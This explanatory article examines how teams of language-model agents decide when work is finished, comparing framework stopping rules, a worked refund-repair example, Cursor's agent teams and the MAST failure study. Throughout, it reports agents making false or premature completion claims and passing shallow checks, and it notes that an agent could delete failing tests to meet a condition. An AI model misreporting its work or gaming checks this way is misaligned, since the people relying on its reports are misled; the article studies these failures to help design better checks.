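# Who may end the work and settle disputes in teams of language-model agents

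## The powers involved in ending a team's work

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop in which it reads its context, acts through a tool or a message, and reads the result. They also assign several agents to one task and give each a role, such as writing code or testing it. Some component of the system then has to accept the team's result as good enough, stop an attempt that isn't making progress, and settle contradictions between agents. Many systems leave it unclear which component does this.

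The loop is easiest to see with a single agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a kit for building agents on its Claude models, follows a request to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first turn (one round of the loop), Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again, and all three now pass. Claude then replies in text that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass. The loop ends because Claude doesn't request another tool in this reply.

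That closing reply is a completion claim, an agent's statement or signal that the task, or its part of the task, is finished. A run is one whole execution, from the request to the final state, including the turns of every team member. Usually a run has an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to the others and collects their results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that hands out tasks and combines what its teammates return. The feature is experimental, and the company lists task coordination and shutdown among its known limitations. A team can also work without a lead. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, one specialist may hand control to another, and the run ends when the active agent gives a final answer and requests no more tool work.

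### Proposing, accepting, stopping and settling

Ending a run involves four powers, and a designer can assign each one to a different holder. The first is the power to propose that the work is complete, which any agent can do by making a completion claim. The second is acceptance, the decision that the claim counts. The third is termination authority, the power to end the run, whether the work is finished, failed or abandoned. The fourth is the power to settle a disagreement, which belongs to an arbiter that may be an agent, a rule or a person.

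These powers can be exercised separately. A spending cap can stop a run even if nothing has checked the work. An arbiter can rule that a disputed requirement applies, but the work may still fail to meet it. A tester can reject a claim but be unable to stop the agents from arguing about the rejection.

In the plain agent loop, however, a single event exercises three of the four powers. A reply without a tool call proposes completion, stops the run, and returns a result that Anthropic's kit labels "success". Because the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, the label would be the same if the reply claimed that three tests had passed when only two had. Programmers can add a check that runs when the agent finishes, but they have to write it themselves. This matters little with one agent and an attentive user, because the user reads the reply and decides whether to accept the work. In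 a team, the reply may go to another program, which starts the next step based on the claim.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, observe that papers on agents explain who performs the work more clearly than who may declare it done, and call the handoff between acting and accepting "often underspecified". Their own design, presented as a case study, separates execution, claim, acceptance and completion: the worker may propose completion but cannot approve it, a verifier with read-only access to the work can veto it, and a separate board handles ambiguous cases. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, make a similar complaint about frameworks that represent a team's work as a graph of steps. The graph shows where a step ends but not who may declare that it ended well. They acknowledge that some platforms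 limit retries and elapsed time and keep their completion conditions in ordinary code. Both groups propose remedies and so have some reason to see a large gap, but the vendors' own descriptions of the loop support their complaint.

### Stopped and finished are different conditions

A run has stopped when no agent will take another turn, and the work is finished when it meets its requirements. A run can stop before the work is finished or continue afterward.

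In the familiar case, a run stops before its work is finished. It may hit a hard limit, a cap on turns, time, tokens or money that applies whatever the agents say. Anthropic's kit then returns an error label instead of "success", and the user can resume the session later with its history intact. In the example above, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. OpenAI adds a deliberate pause, in which a run waits for a person's approval and should then continue from the same state. A run that stops unfinished because an agent wrongly treats the work as done is more troublesome. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of failures in agent workflows, relays a case in which a team produced a design document and stopped without calling the agents that were to implement or validate it, though every agent that had run might have done its own part properly.

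The reverse condition, in which an agent keeps working after the task is done, gets less attention and seems to be common. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the code after every step that a coding agent took and later tested each version out of the agent's sight. The lag is the number of steps from the first version that passes to the end of the run. An agent that makes the right edit at step 10 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 40 steps, or 80% of the run. In successful runs, the median lag was between 35% and 60% of the run across the four main combinations of model and benchmark. Agents spent most of those steps running tests and reading code. Not all of this work was wasted, since the agents could not see the benchmark's tests and had to gather their own evidence. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, later edits broke the code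 and it was still broken when the run ended.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls stopping before the end conditions hold "premature termination" and continuing to act after the final answer "termination miss". Ordinary success rates don't distinguish between the two. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as switching on a lamp, and scored the state of the room separately from the agent's closing report. Two of the models brought about the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but they both did so and closed with a correct report in 37.1% and 17.4%. The weaker model often completed the task and then kept acting until its steps ran out. With a score for the final outcome alone, its trouble would have looked like poor execution. The study tested single agents working from camera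 images, a very different setting from a software team.

A designer can also build a system in which an agent can end its own turn but not the run. In the persistent condition of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the software around the agent sends it back to work, up to six times, whenever it stops before the task is complete.

### One team, four outcomes

Suppose a shop's refund service is faulty, and the owner gives the repair to a team of four: an orchestrator, two coding agents and a testing agent. The service must pass 12 acceptance tests. The run has a hard limit of 60 turns at an average of $0.25 each. After 54 turns nine tests pass. One of the coders now claims that the work is done and that the three remaining failures come from the test environment. The tester objects that they are faults in the code, and the tester is right. Repairing them would take four turns, and running the tests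 again a fifth. (The figures are invented.)

What the owner gets depends on which component has the deciding power.

| Who decides | Turns used | Model cost | Tests passing | What the owner is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coder | 54 | $13.50 | 9 of 12 | Finished |
| The tester | 59 | $14.75 | 12 of 12 | Finished |
| The orchestrator | 55 | $13.75 | 9 of 12 | Unfinished, with three failures listed |
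| Nobody | 60 | $15.00 | 9 of 12 | Turn limit reached |

If the coder decides when the work is finished, its claim of completion also counts as acceptance, and the run stops at once. This outcome has the smallest bill, but it is a false success, a completion claim that the actual state of the service contradicts, and the owner has no reason to check. Suppose one of the three faults pays a customer twice when the same request arrives twice. With 1,000 refunds a week averaging $40, and one request in 200 duplicated, the shop loses $200 a week until somebody notices.

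With the tester in charge, the tester rejects the claim, the coders go back to work, and the owner gets a working service for another $1.25. This is the best outcome in the table, but it depends on the tester being right. If the test environment had caused the failures, the same tester would have rejected a working service until turn 60, and the owner would have paid $15.00 for finished work marked as unfinished.

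The outcome in the orchestrator's row is one of several it could have produced. Unless it runs the tests itself, it has only two contradictory messages to go on. Siding with the coder would give the outcome in the first row, and siding with the tester would give the one in the second. Here it estimates that the six remaining turns probably won't be enough, so it uses one of them to write an honest summary. This is a mistake, since five would have been enough, but it does fairly little harm. The owner knows which tests fail and can resume the run, though this takes some attention and delays the work.

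When nobody has the power to end the work, the owner pays the most in model charges and knows the least about how far the team got. The coder repeats its claim and the tester repeats its objection for six turns without improving the service. In Anthropic's kit, a run that hits its turn limit returns no final text, so the owner would have to work out the team's progress from the files and the log. The kit also sets no limit by default, so the exchange could continue indefinitely unless the programmer sets one.

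### Stopping too early and continuing too long

A team can stop too early, by accepting unfinished work or giving up on work it could have finished. It can also continue too long, by refusing finished work or persisting with a hopeless attempt. A rule that makes one of these errors rarer will often make the other more common.

*BAGEN* (2026) reports on a policy that ends a run as soon as the model predicts that the run can't succeed. Across models, the policy saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most, 64%, but also had the highest rate of "false aborts" (stopping runs that would have succeeded), at 6.6%. The more cautious Opus saved 28% and had a false-abort rate of 2.2%.

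Accepting work involves the same trade-off. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested several stopping rules on recorded tasks, some supported by evidence and others with a planted defect such as a missing answer or a forged reference. A permissive critic accepted 252 of the 288 defective records and refused none of the 36 sound ones. A stricter critic, a language model that read the full record, accepted only 56 of the defective records but also refused 18 of the 36 sound ones. Liu points out that a rule that always continues is useless, even though it never wrongly accepts anything.

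Such a rule can arise by accident. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents copy and delete files in a live multi-site storage service, with a deadline of 30 seconds. For copying, 33 of 56 attempts met the deadline. Relying on the agents' own reports meant accepting 21 of the 23 failures and missing nine of the successes, where no agent had reported completion. A language model that judged the transcripts without seeing the storage accepted none of the failures, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 successes. For deletion, it accepted none of the 16 failures and none of the 40 successes. It mostly returned no verdict, which has the same effect as a refusal for a user waiting on an answer.

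How sure a team should be before it accepts work depends on the cost of each error. Let *A* be the cost of accepting unfinished work, *R* the cost of refusing finished work, and *p* the probability that the work is finished. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, that is, when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). For the refund service, suppose *A* is $200, for one week of double payments, and *R* is $11.50, for the six remaining turns and $10 of somebody's time. The team should then accept only if it is about 95% sure that the work is finished. If the same code were a throwaway draft, and wrongly accepting it cost $2, the team would need to be only about 15% sure.

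A rule with a fixed amount of evidence must trade wrong acceptances against wrong refusals, but better evidence can reduce both. In Orzechowski and colleagues' copying task, checking the storage once, when the agent reported, would have produced one wrong acceptance and no wrong refusals. On the deletion task, the same check would have accepted nine of the 16 failures. Liu's own rule, which traces every part of an answer back to the recorded evidence and recomputes it, made neither error on the recorded tasks. Liu concedes that the tasks were synthetic and that the planted defects matched what the rule checks for, which favours the rule.

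Gathering evidence also costs money. In a further test with live agents, Liu's rule needed 0.9 more decision turns per run than the controller it replaced, which added about a quarter of a cent. When Orzechowski and colleagues used continuous observation of the storage to decide what counted as complete, model charges rose by 5–17% for the two models whose bills they could compare. The same increase would add between $0.68 and $2.30 to the refund team's bill of $13.50.

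## Choosing which component may end the run

In the refund example, the same 54 turns of work led to four outcomes, depending on which component held the deciding power. Most developers build on a framework, a library that supplies a ready-made agent loop, and its stopping rule assigns that power unless they replace it.

### The rules that frameworks supply

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined how the loop in each of 17 widely used frameworks decides whether to continue after a turn, and where the signal for that decision comes from. They defined three families of answer in advance. In the model-emitted family, the loop acts on something the model generated, such as an agreed word. In the runtime-owned family, program code decides from the recorded state of the work or from a counter. The hybrid family covers frameworks that offer both.

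In normal use, 13 of the frameworks rely on a model-emitted signal and three on a runtime-owned one. LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) have features of both kinds, but the count goes by the usual way of using each. CrewAI stayed unclassified, because its documentation gives a cap on iterations and no rule for normal completion. The recorded rules divide up like this:

| What ends the run in normal use | Frameworks | Number |
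|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | 6 |
| A call to a finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) | 3 |
| An agreed word in a message | CAMEL, AutoGen | 2 |
| A model signal of undocumented form | MetaGPT, Mastra | 2 |
| Program state or a counter | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel | 3 |
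| Unclassified | CrewAI | 1 |

Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so the 13 out of 17 can't be generalized to all frameworks. They also relied mainly on documentation from August and September 2026, and defaults change. As a partial check, they read the source code of five other systems that ship inside products, including Home Assistant (home automation) and OpenHands (a coding agent). All five check the model's output for tool calls, and three of them also have a cap.

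### A reply without a tool call

The most common rule ends the run when the model produces output without calling a tool. OpenAI's kit treats a model's output as final if "it produces text output with the desired type, and there are no tool calls". In Anthropic's kit, "turns continue until Claude produces output with no tool calls". The rules differ only in OpenAI's condition about type, which lets a developer require the final answer to be a record with set fields, such as the number of passing tests. A stray sentence then doesn't count as an answer, but a record with the right fields does, even if one of its numbers is wrong.

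Under this rule, the model doesn't have to remember a code word or call an extra tool to end the run. But a model may also write text without calling a tool when it has a question, announces its next step or reports progress, and each of those messages ends the run too. In Wang and colleagues' simulated sessions, 45.5% of the runs under a no-tool-call rule stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, which passed control to a user who had nothing to add. A person can type "go on", but a program waiting for the refund team's result will probably treat the message as the result.

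When an OpenHands agent replies with text and no tool call, the software sets the run's status to FINISHED, which its code defines as having completed the current task. A detector assigns a separate status, STUCK, to runs that can't proceed. An agent that replies without a tool call halfway through its work is therefore marked FINISHED, and anyone who counts FINISHED runs as successes will include that run.

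### An agreed word

A developer can instead tell an agent to write a particular word when the work is done, and have the program stop when that word appears. CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which two language models converse, is an early example. One model plays a user who gives instructions, and the other plays an assistant who carries them out. The loop ends when the first model's message contains a fixed task-done marker. Only the agent that set the work can end it this way, which is sensible, though that agent has only the assistant's messages to judge by.

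AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of conversing agents, offers several stopping rules, one of which relies on an agreed word. In the examples in *Termination*, a page of the AutoGen documentation, one agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris and a critic comments on it. The critic's instructions are to respond with "APPROVE" once the poet has addressed its feedback, and the program ends the run when that word appears in a message.

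How the program searches for the text affects when the run ends. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._termination*, from an early version of AutoGen, uses a plain substring test. If the text is "APPROVE", the run ends when those letters appear in capitals anywhere in a message. "NOT APPROVED" and "DISAPPROVE" would therefore end the run, but "Approved, nice work" would not.

Suppose the refund team uses this rule, with the tester as critic. After 54 turns, nine of the 12 tests pass, and the tester writes "I cannot APPROVE this yet: three tests still fail." The program finds the word "APPROVE" and stops the run, even though the tester had the authority to refuse and was right to do so. The owner pays $13.50 for a service that fails three tests, just as if the coder had held the power to end the run. AutoGen would record the reason for stopping as "Text 'APPROVE' mentioned",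 so a program that starts the next step based on that reason would put the faulty service into use, at a loss of $200 a week.

Microsoft's reference page for these rules, *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, describes an optional setting called "sources" that limits the search to messages from named agents. Without it, a coder could end the run by writing "Please APPROVE this fix". The setting would not have helped in the refund run, where the tester itself wrote the word. Using a string that nobody writes in ordinary prose makes an accidental stop less likely, but an agent may still quote the string while explaining that it isn't ready to use it.

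Langroid, another framework for teams of agents, ends a task by default when a response contains the signal DONE. It also has a switch to turn such signals off, for cases where a response might contain one by accident.

The opposite error is an agent that forgets the word. Wang and colleagues compared a set-up based on markers with one based on the absence of tool calls, using eight models and 12 scenarios with six repetitions each. The marker set-up completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks. Some 22.7% of its sessions stopped because a required marker was missing, and only 1.6% because the agent announced completion too soon. Only the marker set-up carried the extra reporting instructions, so the gap can't be put down to the stopping rule alone. Still, the no-tool-call rule came out ahead in spite of all its stalls, and that ought to discourage anyone from adopting markers as the obvious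 improvement. (The study's main experiments, on whether models report their progress accurately at all, concern how far to trust the signal.)

### A finishing tool

A finishing tool requires the agent to make a named, structured request to end the run. In smolagents, Hugging Face's small agent library, the tool is called "final_answer". In Google's ADK, a now-deprecated loop had an "exit_loop" tool and an optional cap on iterations, and its successor has a "finish_task" tool.

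Microsoft shows the same haiku team with this arrangement. The critic gets a function called "approve", and the run ends once that function has executed. In the printed example, the critic suggests mentioning the Seine or a landmark, the poet adds the river and the Eiffel Tower, and the critic calls the function. A refusal in prose can't trigger this rule. In the refund run, the tester's "I cannot APPROVE this yet" would have been an ordinary message, the coders would have gone back to work, and the run would have ended after 59 turns with all 12 tests passing, at a cost of $14.75.

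The stopping condition printed in Microsoft's example checks only the name of the function that ran, not what it returned. The "approve" function in the example contains no instructions, so calling it only signals approval. A developer might reasonably put the 12 tests inside it and have it return a refusal if any of them fails, but that refusal would end the run just as an approval would. To keep the run going after a refusal, the developer has to write a condition that checks the result.

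Giving an agent the finishing tool lets it end the run, so if every agent has the tool, any of them can end it. Langroid has developers enable its equivalent, DoneTool, for each agent separately, so they can easily give it to a reviewer and not to the workers. The agent must still call the tool at the right time. Calling it too early produces the same false success as a premature reply, and if the agent never calls it, the run needs another way to end.

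### Several conditions at once

AutoGen lets developers combine rules for ending a run, and its 11 built-in conditions are a fair list of what a program can watch for. Three count messages, tokens or seconds. One looks for a piece of text. Five respond to the kind of message or its sender: a request to hand over to a named target, any response from a given agent, a plain text message, a special stop message, or the result of a named function. One lets an outside program stop the run, for example through a Stop button. The last runs the developer's own test on the latest messages.

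In AutoGen's group conversations, the program checks these conditions once after each agent responds. A response can include many internal messages, such as tool calls and their results, which the program checks together. If an agent begins a two-minute response 10 seconds into the run, a 60-second limit therefore doesn't interrupt it, and the team stops after about 130 seconds.

Developers combine stopping conditions with OR or AND. Microsoft's example of OR ends the run after ten messages or when the critic approves, whichever comes first, and the result records which condition ended it. A program that receives the result needs to check that record, because the critic has not approved the work if the run ended at ten messages.

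When two conditions are joined with AND in the early code from Microsoft, the first one met stays met while the program waits for the other. Suppose a team must exchange at least ten messages and have the critic's approval. If the critic approves at message 4 but reports a fault at message 8, the program still stops the run at message 10, even though the critic has withdrawn its approval. AND also makes ten messages a minimum rather than the maximum it would be with OR, so the run has no limit if the critic never approves.

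In the first printed haiku conversation, the only stopping condition is a cap of three messages, including the user's request. The critic objects that the opening line, "Gentle rain whispers", has four syllables (it has five), and the run stops before the poet can answer. When the run resumes, the poet offers a new line and the critic writes "APPROVE". The run continues because no condition checks for that word, and the poet uses the last message to thank the critic.

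Microsoft Agent Framework has replaced both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's other agent library. Microsoft (2026) announced its version 1.0 on April 3 and advised AutoGen's users to migrate. The trade article *Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0* describes AutoGen as being in maintenance mode, with security patches and bug fixes still to come, but AutoGen's project page says that AutoGen is community-managed and that responses may be limited. The rules above are still worth knowing because teams built on AutoGen remain in use and the substring test is easy to reinvent.

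### An orchestrator with a progress record

The rules so far each respond to a single event, whereas an orchestrator can take the whole conversation into account. The best-known example is Magentic-One, which Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2024. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, handle files, and write and run code.

The orchestrator keeps two written records, which the designers call ledgers. The task ledger holds the facts given in the request, the facts that the team must look up or work out, some educated guesses, and a plan. The progress ledger belongs to the current attempt. Each round, the orchestrator fills it in by answering five questions:

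- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the orchestrator ends the work and writes the final answer. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. When the counter passes a threshold (two in the original experiments), the orchestrator stops the current attempt, considers what went wrong, rewrites the task ledger and the plan, and starts again. It can also end the run when it reaches a limit on time or attempts, and give its best guess.

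The workers have no part in these decisions. The coding agent's instructions at first told it to write TERMINATE when it had finished. In January 2025, afourney (2025) removed that instruction in a change to the project's code, *Adjusted M1 agent system prompt to remove TERMINATE*, explaining that the orchestrator handles termination and the word "is just ignored".

The stall counter would have helped the refund team only if its threshold had been low enough. Suppose every repeated claim or objection after turn 54 counts as one stalled round and uses one turn, and the orchestrator's own calls don't count as turns. The counter reaches three at turn 57, which passes the threshold of two and prompts a new plan. Three turns are left, but the repair and the final test need five. With a threshold of zero, the orchestrator would have made its new plan after turn 55, with exactly five turns left.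 But a threshold of zero also discards a sound plan after a single stalled round. The right threshold depends on how many turns remain, and a fixed number can't adjust for that.

A greater weakness is that the orchestrator, also a language model, answers the first question mostly from what the other agents have written. A coder's confident message that all 12 tests pass can therefore produce a yes, unless the orchestrator has the tests run and sees the output. But the orchestrator can recognise when a team is repeating itself without making progress, which simpler rules such as a word search or a check for tool calls cannot do. Microsoft has kept the design in its new framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) lists the "magentic" pattern, in which a manager agent decides how the team should work, among the five that the framework supports as stable.

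### Program code and counters

In the three runtime-owned frameworks in the survey, the runtime, rather than the model, controls when the run ends. A LlamaIndex workflow stops as soon as one of its steps returns a stop event. A loop in Dify, a tool for building AI applications, ends when a condition holds, when it has repeated a set number of times, or when it reaches an exit step. Developers who build their own graph in LangGraph can do something similar with branches that depend on recorded state.

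For the refund service, such a program could run the 12 tests after every change and end the run when all 12 pass. The coders would need four more turns and the tester none, so the run would end after 58 turns at $14.50. Before the cost of running the tests, that is $1.00 more than the run the coder ended and $0.25 less than the run the tester ended.

A program that decides when to end the run can fail if its stopping condition is badly worded. If it stops when no test fails, a coder can meet the condition by deleting the failing tests. Requiring 12 named tests to pass prevents this, but the program will still miss any fault that those tests don't cover. Many tasks also have no such test. For example, no program can establish from recorded state that a report is persuasive or that a haiku is good.

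Some conditions that look like checks on state only record that certain events took place. With Langroid, a developer can end a task after a set sequence of events, such as a reply from the model, a call to a calculator, the handling of that call, and another reply. The events must follow one another directly, so a user's interruption breaks the sequence. The rule establishes that the agent used the calculator and then wrote something, but not that it entered the right sum. Langroid's patterns can also search for words, and one of its examples looks for "complete", "done" or "finished", so "not finished" could again trigger a match.

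A counter is the crudest form of program control. Semantic Kernel is in the runtime-owned family because it caps iterations, at five by default. Wang and colleagues call such a cap a backstop that gives no evidence of completion. In the newer, beta version of AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, a conversation in which agents speak in rotation ends when it reaches its maximum number of turns. AG2's *Migration from Group Chat* shows that the recorded reason is "round_robin_complete", a label that can again mislead because the task may be unfinished.

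### What follows an agent's turn

AutoGen's conditions determine whether the team stops, and a separate mechanism picks the next speaker. AG2's *Agent Orchestration*, which documents an earlier version of AG2, describes a single rule called AfterWork that covers both. When an agent finishes its part without naming a successor, AfterWork either passes control to another agent, a manager, or a person, or ends the run.

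The documentation applies this to checking payments. One agent approves routine payments and asks a person about suspicious ones. When it finishes, the manager, also a language model, picks a second agent to write a summary. The person reads the summary and types "exit". The person has the final say but may not check carefully before using it. In the printed run, a single "approve" clears three flagged payments totaling $58,000.

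AG2 then automates the ending. The summary agent adds a fixed marker to its report, and the program stops when it finds the marker in a message. This saves the person's time but removes the only reader of the summary. The agent presumably wrote a summary above the marker, but the marker doesn't prove that it did.

When an agent finishes its turn without handing over, the default determines what happens next. If the default is to end the run, a missed handover leaves the later steps undone. If the default is to return to the manager, a missed handover does little harm, but the run continues until the manager, a person or a limit stops it.

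### Agents run by different organisations

Everything above assumes that one developer controls the whole team. When one company's agent delegates work to another company's agent, neither company can install a stopping rule in the other's software. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, sets out how such agents exchange work. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports A2A so that its agents can work with agents on other frameworks.

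In the protocol, a client sends a task to a remote agent, which carries it out and sets its state. The task may be submitted, in progress, or waiting for more input or authorisation. It ends in one of four final states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The client can't set any of these. It may request cancellation, and the remote agent should then try to cancel the task, but the attempt may fail, or the agent may reply that the task is no longer cancelable. A task in a final state can't restart, so a client that wants more work done has to open a new task, which can refer back to the old one.

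The "completed" state is a completion claim by the remote agent, and the protocol has no state for the client's acceptance. Suppose the shop sends its refund repair to an outside contractor's agent, which marks the task completed with nine of 12 tests passing. The shop's agent can run the tests and find the three failures, but it can't change the state to failed or reopen the task, so it can only send a second task for the remaining repairs. Whether the shop pays for the first task depends on the contract, so the shop should write the 12 tests into it beforehand.

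The options compare as follows:

| What ends the run | Who holds the power | What the decision depends on | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | The agent at work | The form of its latest output | A question or a progress note ends the run |
| An agreed word | Any agent whose messages the program searches | The text of a message | A refusal that contains the word counts as approval |
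| A finishing tool | Any agent that has the tool | The name of the function called | The agent calls it too early, or never |
| An orchestrator's judgement | The orchestrator | The conversation and its own records | It believes a worker's mistaken report |
| A test of program state | The developer who wrote the test | Files, test results or recorded events | The condition holds but the work is still faulty |
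| A counter | The developer who set the number | Turns, tokens or time used | It cuts off work that was nearly done |
| A person's instruction | The person | Whatever the team shows them | They approve without looking closely |
| A final state under A2A | The remote agent | The remote agent's own criteria | The client receives "completed" for work it would refuse |

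## What happens when no agent can close the task

In every arrangement described so far, some agent, program or person can end the run. A developer can also leave that power unassigned and hope that capable agents will work out among themselves what remains to be done and stop when it is finished. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, tried something close to this before moving to a more structured team of hundreds of agents.

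### Cursor's flat team and its successors

The company's first account, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), describes a team in which all the agents had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. They spent most of their time waiting, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three.

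Cursor then dropped the lock and had the system reject an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole program work, and the code kept changing for long periods without progress. A count of finished tasks might still have looked good, since each small change could be complete in itself.

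The next design separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account from February 2026, also describes an executor, a lead agent with sole responsibility for seeing the plan completed. After the executor finished, the judge decided whether the work was complete and whether to run another round, so it held both acceptance and termination authority. Lin credits the separate roles with solving many of the coordination problems.

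The team had to wait for its slowest worker, and a plan fixed at the start couldn't adapt to new problems, so Cursor merged the planner into the executor and let it run continuously. Cursor then removed the judge "to keep the system simple", because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor claimed completion too early, paused at random, did the workers' coding itself and refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many jobs at once, and lists nine, including deciding whether the loop was done.

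In Cursor's final design, a root planner owns the user's whole request and can hand parts of it to subplanners, each of which fully owns its part. A worker completes one task and sends one report to the planner that asked for it. Every piece of work therefore has an owner, unlike in the flat team. But Cursor didn't bring back the judge, and Lin names no component that decides when the whole project is finished. A planner that considers itself done keeps receiving reports and may start planning again, so presumably a person or a time limit ended the runs.

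Cursor also removed its central integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged the workers' changes, because it quickly became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be fully correct also slowed the team, since one small error could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Lin chose to tolerate a low, steady rate of errors and recommended a separate clean-up before release. Each part of the work can have an owner without all of it having to pass through one agent.

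These posts are Cursor's account of its own product research, and they include no controlled comparison. Cursor changed its models and instructions along with the team's structure, and Lin says that the instructions mattered more than either the models or the surrounding software. The judge may therefore have contributed little to the improvement that followed its introduction, and something other than its removal may have caused the agents' later early claims of completion. Both posts describe a run of about a week in which the agents wrote most of a web browser, but they don't make clear whether the team still had a judge during that run.

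### Busy without progress

In July 2026 Cursor ran its earlier and newer systems on the same task, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, and hidden tests measured their progress. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the newer system scored higher with every combination of models.

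The old system failed when run with the model Grok 4.5. It saved 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, but it also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when agents make incompatible changes to the same code. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of them. The conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor's staff paused the run. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

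Programmers call this condition livelock, in which agents keep acting and responding to one another without net progress. Deadlock, in which each agent waits for another, is easy to spot because the team goes quiet. A livelocked team may look unusually productive, and anyone who judged the old run by its number of saved changes would have thought it was far ahead.

The comparison is better than Cursor's earlier evidence because both systems had the same models and the same amount of time. But the new system differed in many ways, including shared design documents, a neutral agent for merge conflicts and several kinds of reviewer, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences prevented the livelock.

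The refund team fell into a small livelock when nobody had the power to decide, and only the turn limit stopped it. Suppose the owner had left the team running overnight without a limit, and each turn took a minute and cost $0.25. Twelve hours of the same argument would have cost $180, and still only nine of the 12 tests would have passed.

### How often teams fail to end properly

Cursor's experience can't show how common these failures are. The best-known attempt to count them is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts first read the full records of 150 runs, called traces, which came from five systems and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They noted whatever went wrong, without a list prepared in advance, and identified 14 kinds of failure.

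Three of the experts then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and revised the definitions. They repeated this twice with new traces, and in the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People who have just written the definitions together ought to agree well, so a further test on two systems that hadn't been used to develop the list is more informative. Kappa in that test was 0.79.

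The revised version of October 2025 covers 1,642 traces from seven systems. That was too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them using the definitions and some worked examples. On traces that the experts had also labelled, its agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported. Without the worked examples, kappa fell to 0.58.

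Five of the 14 kinds concern the end of a run or the check that should come before it:

| Failure | What happens | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Agents repeat steps they have already taken | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong result | 9.1% |
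| No or incomplete verification | Nothing checks the work, or the check leaves out something important | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |

The percentages for all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100, so they must be shares of the failures found rather than of runs. Continuing past completion therefore made up 12.4% of failures, which doesn't mean that it happened in 12.4% of runs. The five kinds in the table make up a little over half of the failures.

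Failing to recognise completion was twice as common as stopping early, which fits the long tails of unnecessary steps that Cim and colleagues measured in single coding agents. But stopping early can be more harmful, because it leaves the user with unfinished work, while an agent that continues too long may only waste money.

The verification failures often occurred even though the system had checked its work, because the checks were shallow. ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, such as chief executive and chief product officer, produced a chess program that passed its reviews but was unusable. The reviews checked things like whether the code compiled, but nobody had tested the program against the rules of chess.

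ChatDev also provides the study's most direct evidence on who may end a discussion. Its chief product officer could close a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the last word, which contributed to a 9.4% rise in the rate of successful tasks. Adding a check of the finished program against its overall purpose produced a 15.6% rise. The benchmark is small, with 30 ChatDev runs in the dataset for the model used, so the 9.4% rise may amount to about three programs.

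The systems failed in different ways. AppWorld, in which a central agent directs others without a fixed workflow, often stopped too early, perhaps because nothing in its structure marked the end. OpenManus tended to repeat steps. These patterns come from only 30 traces per system.

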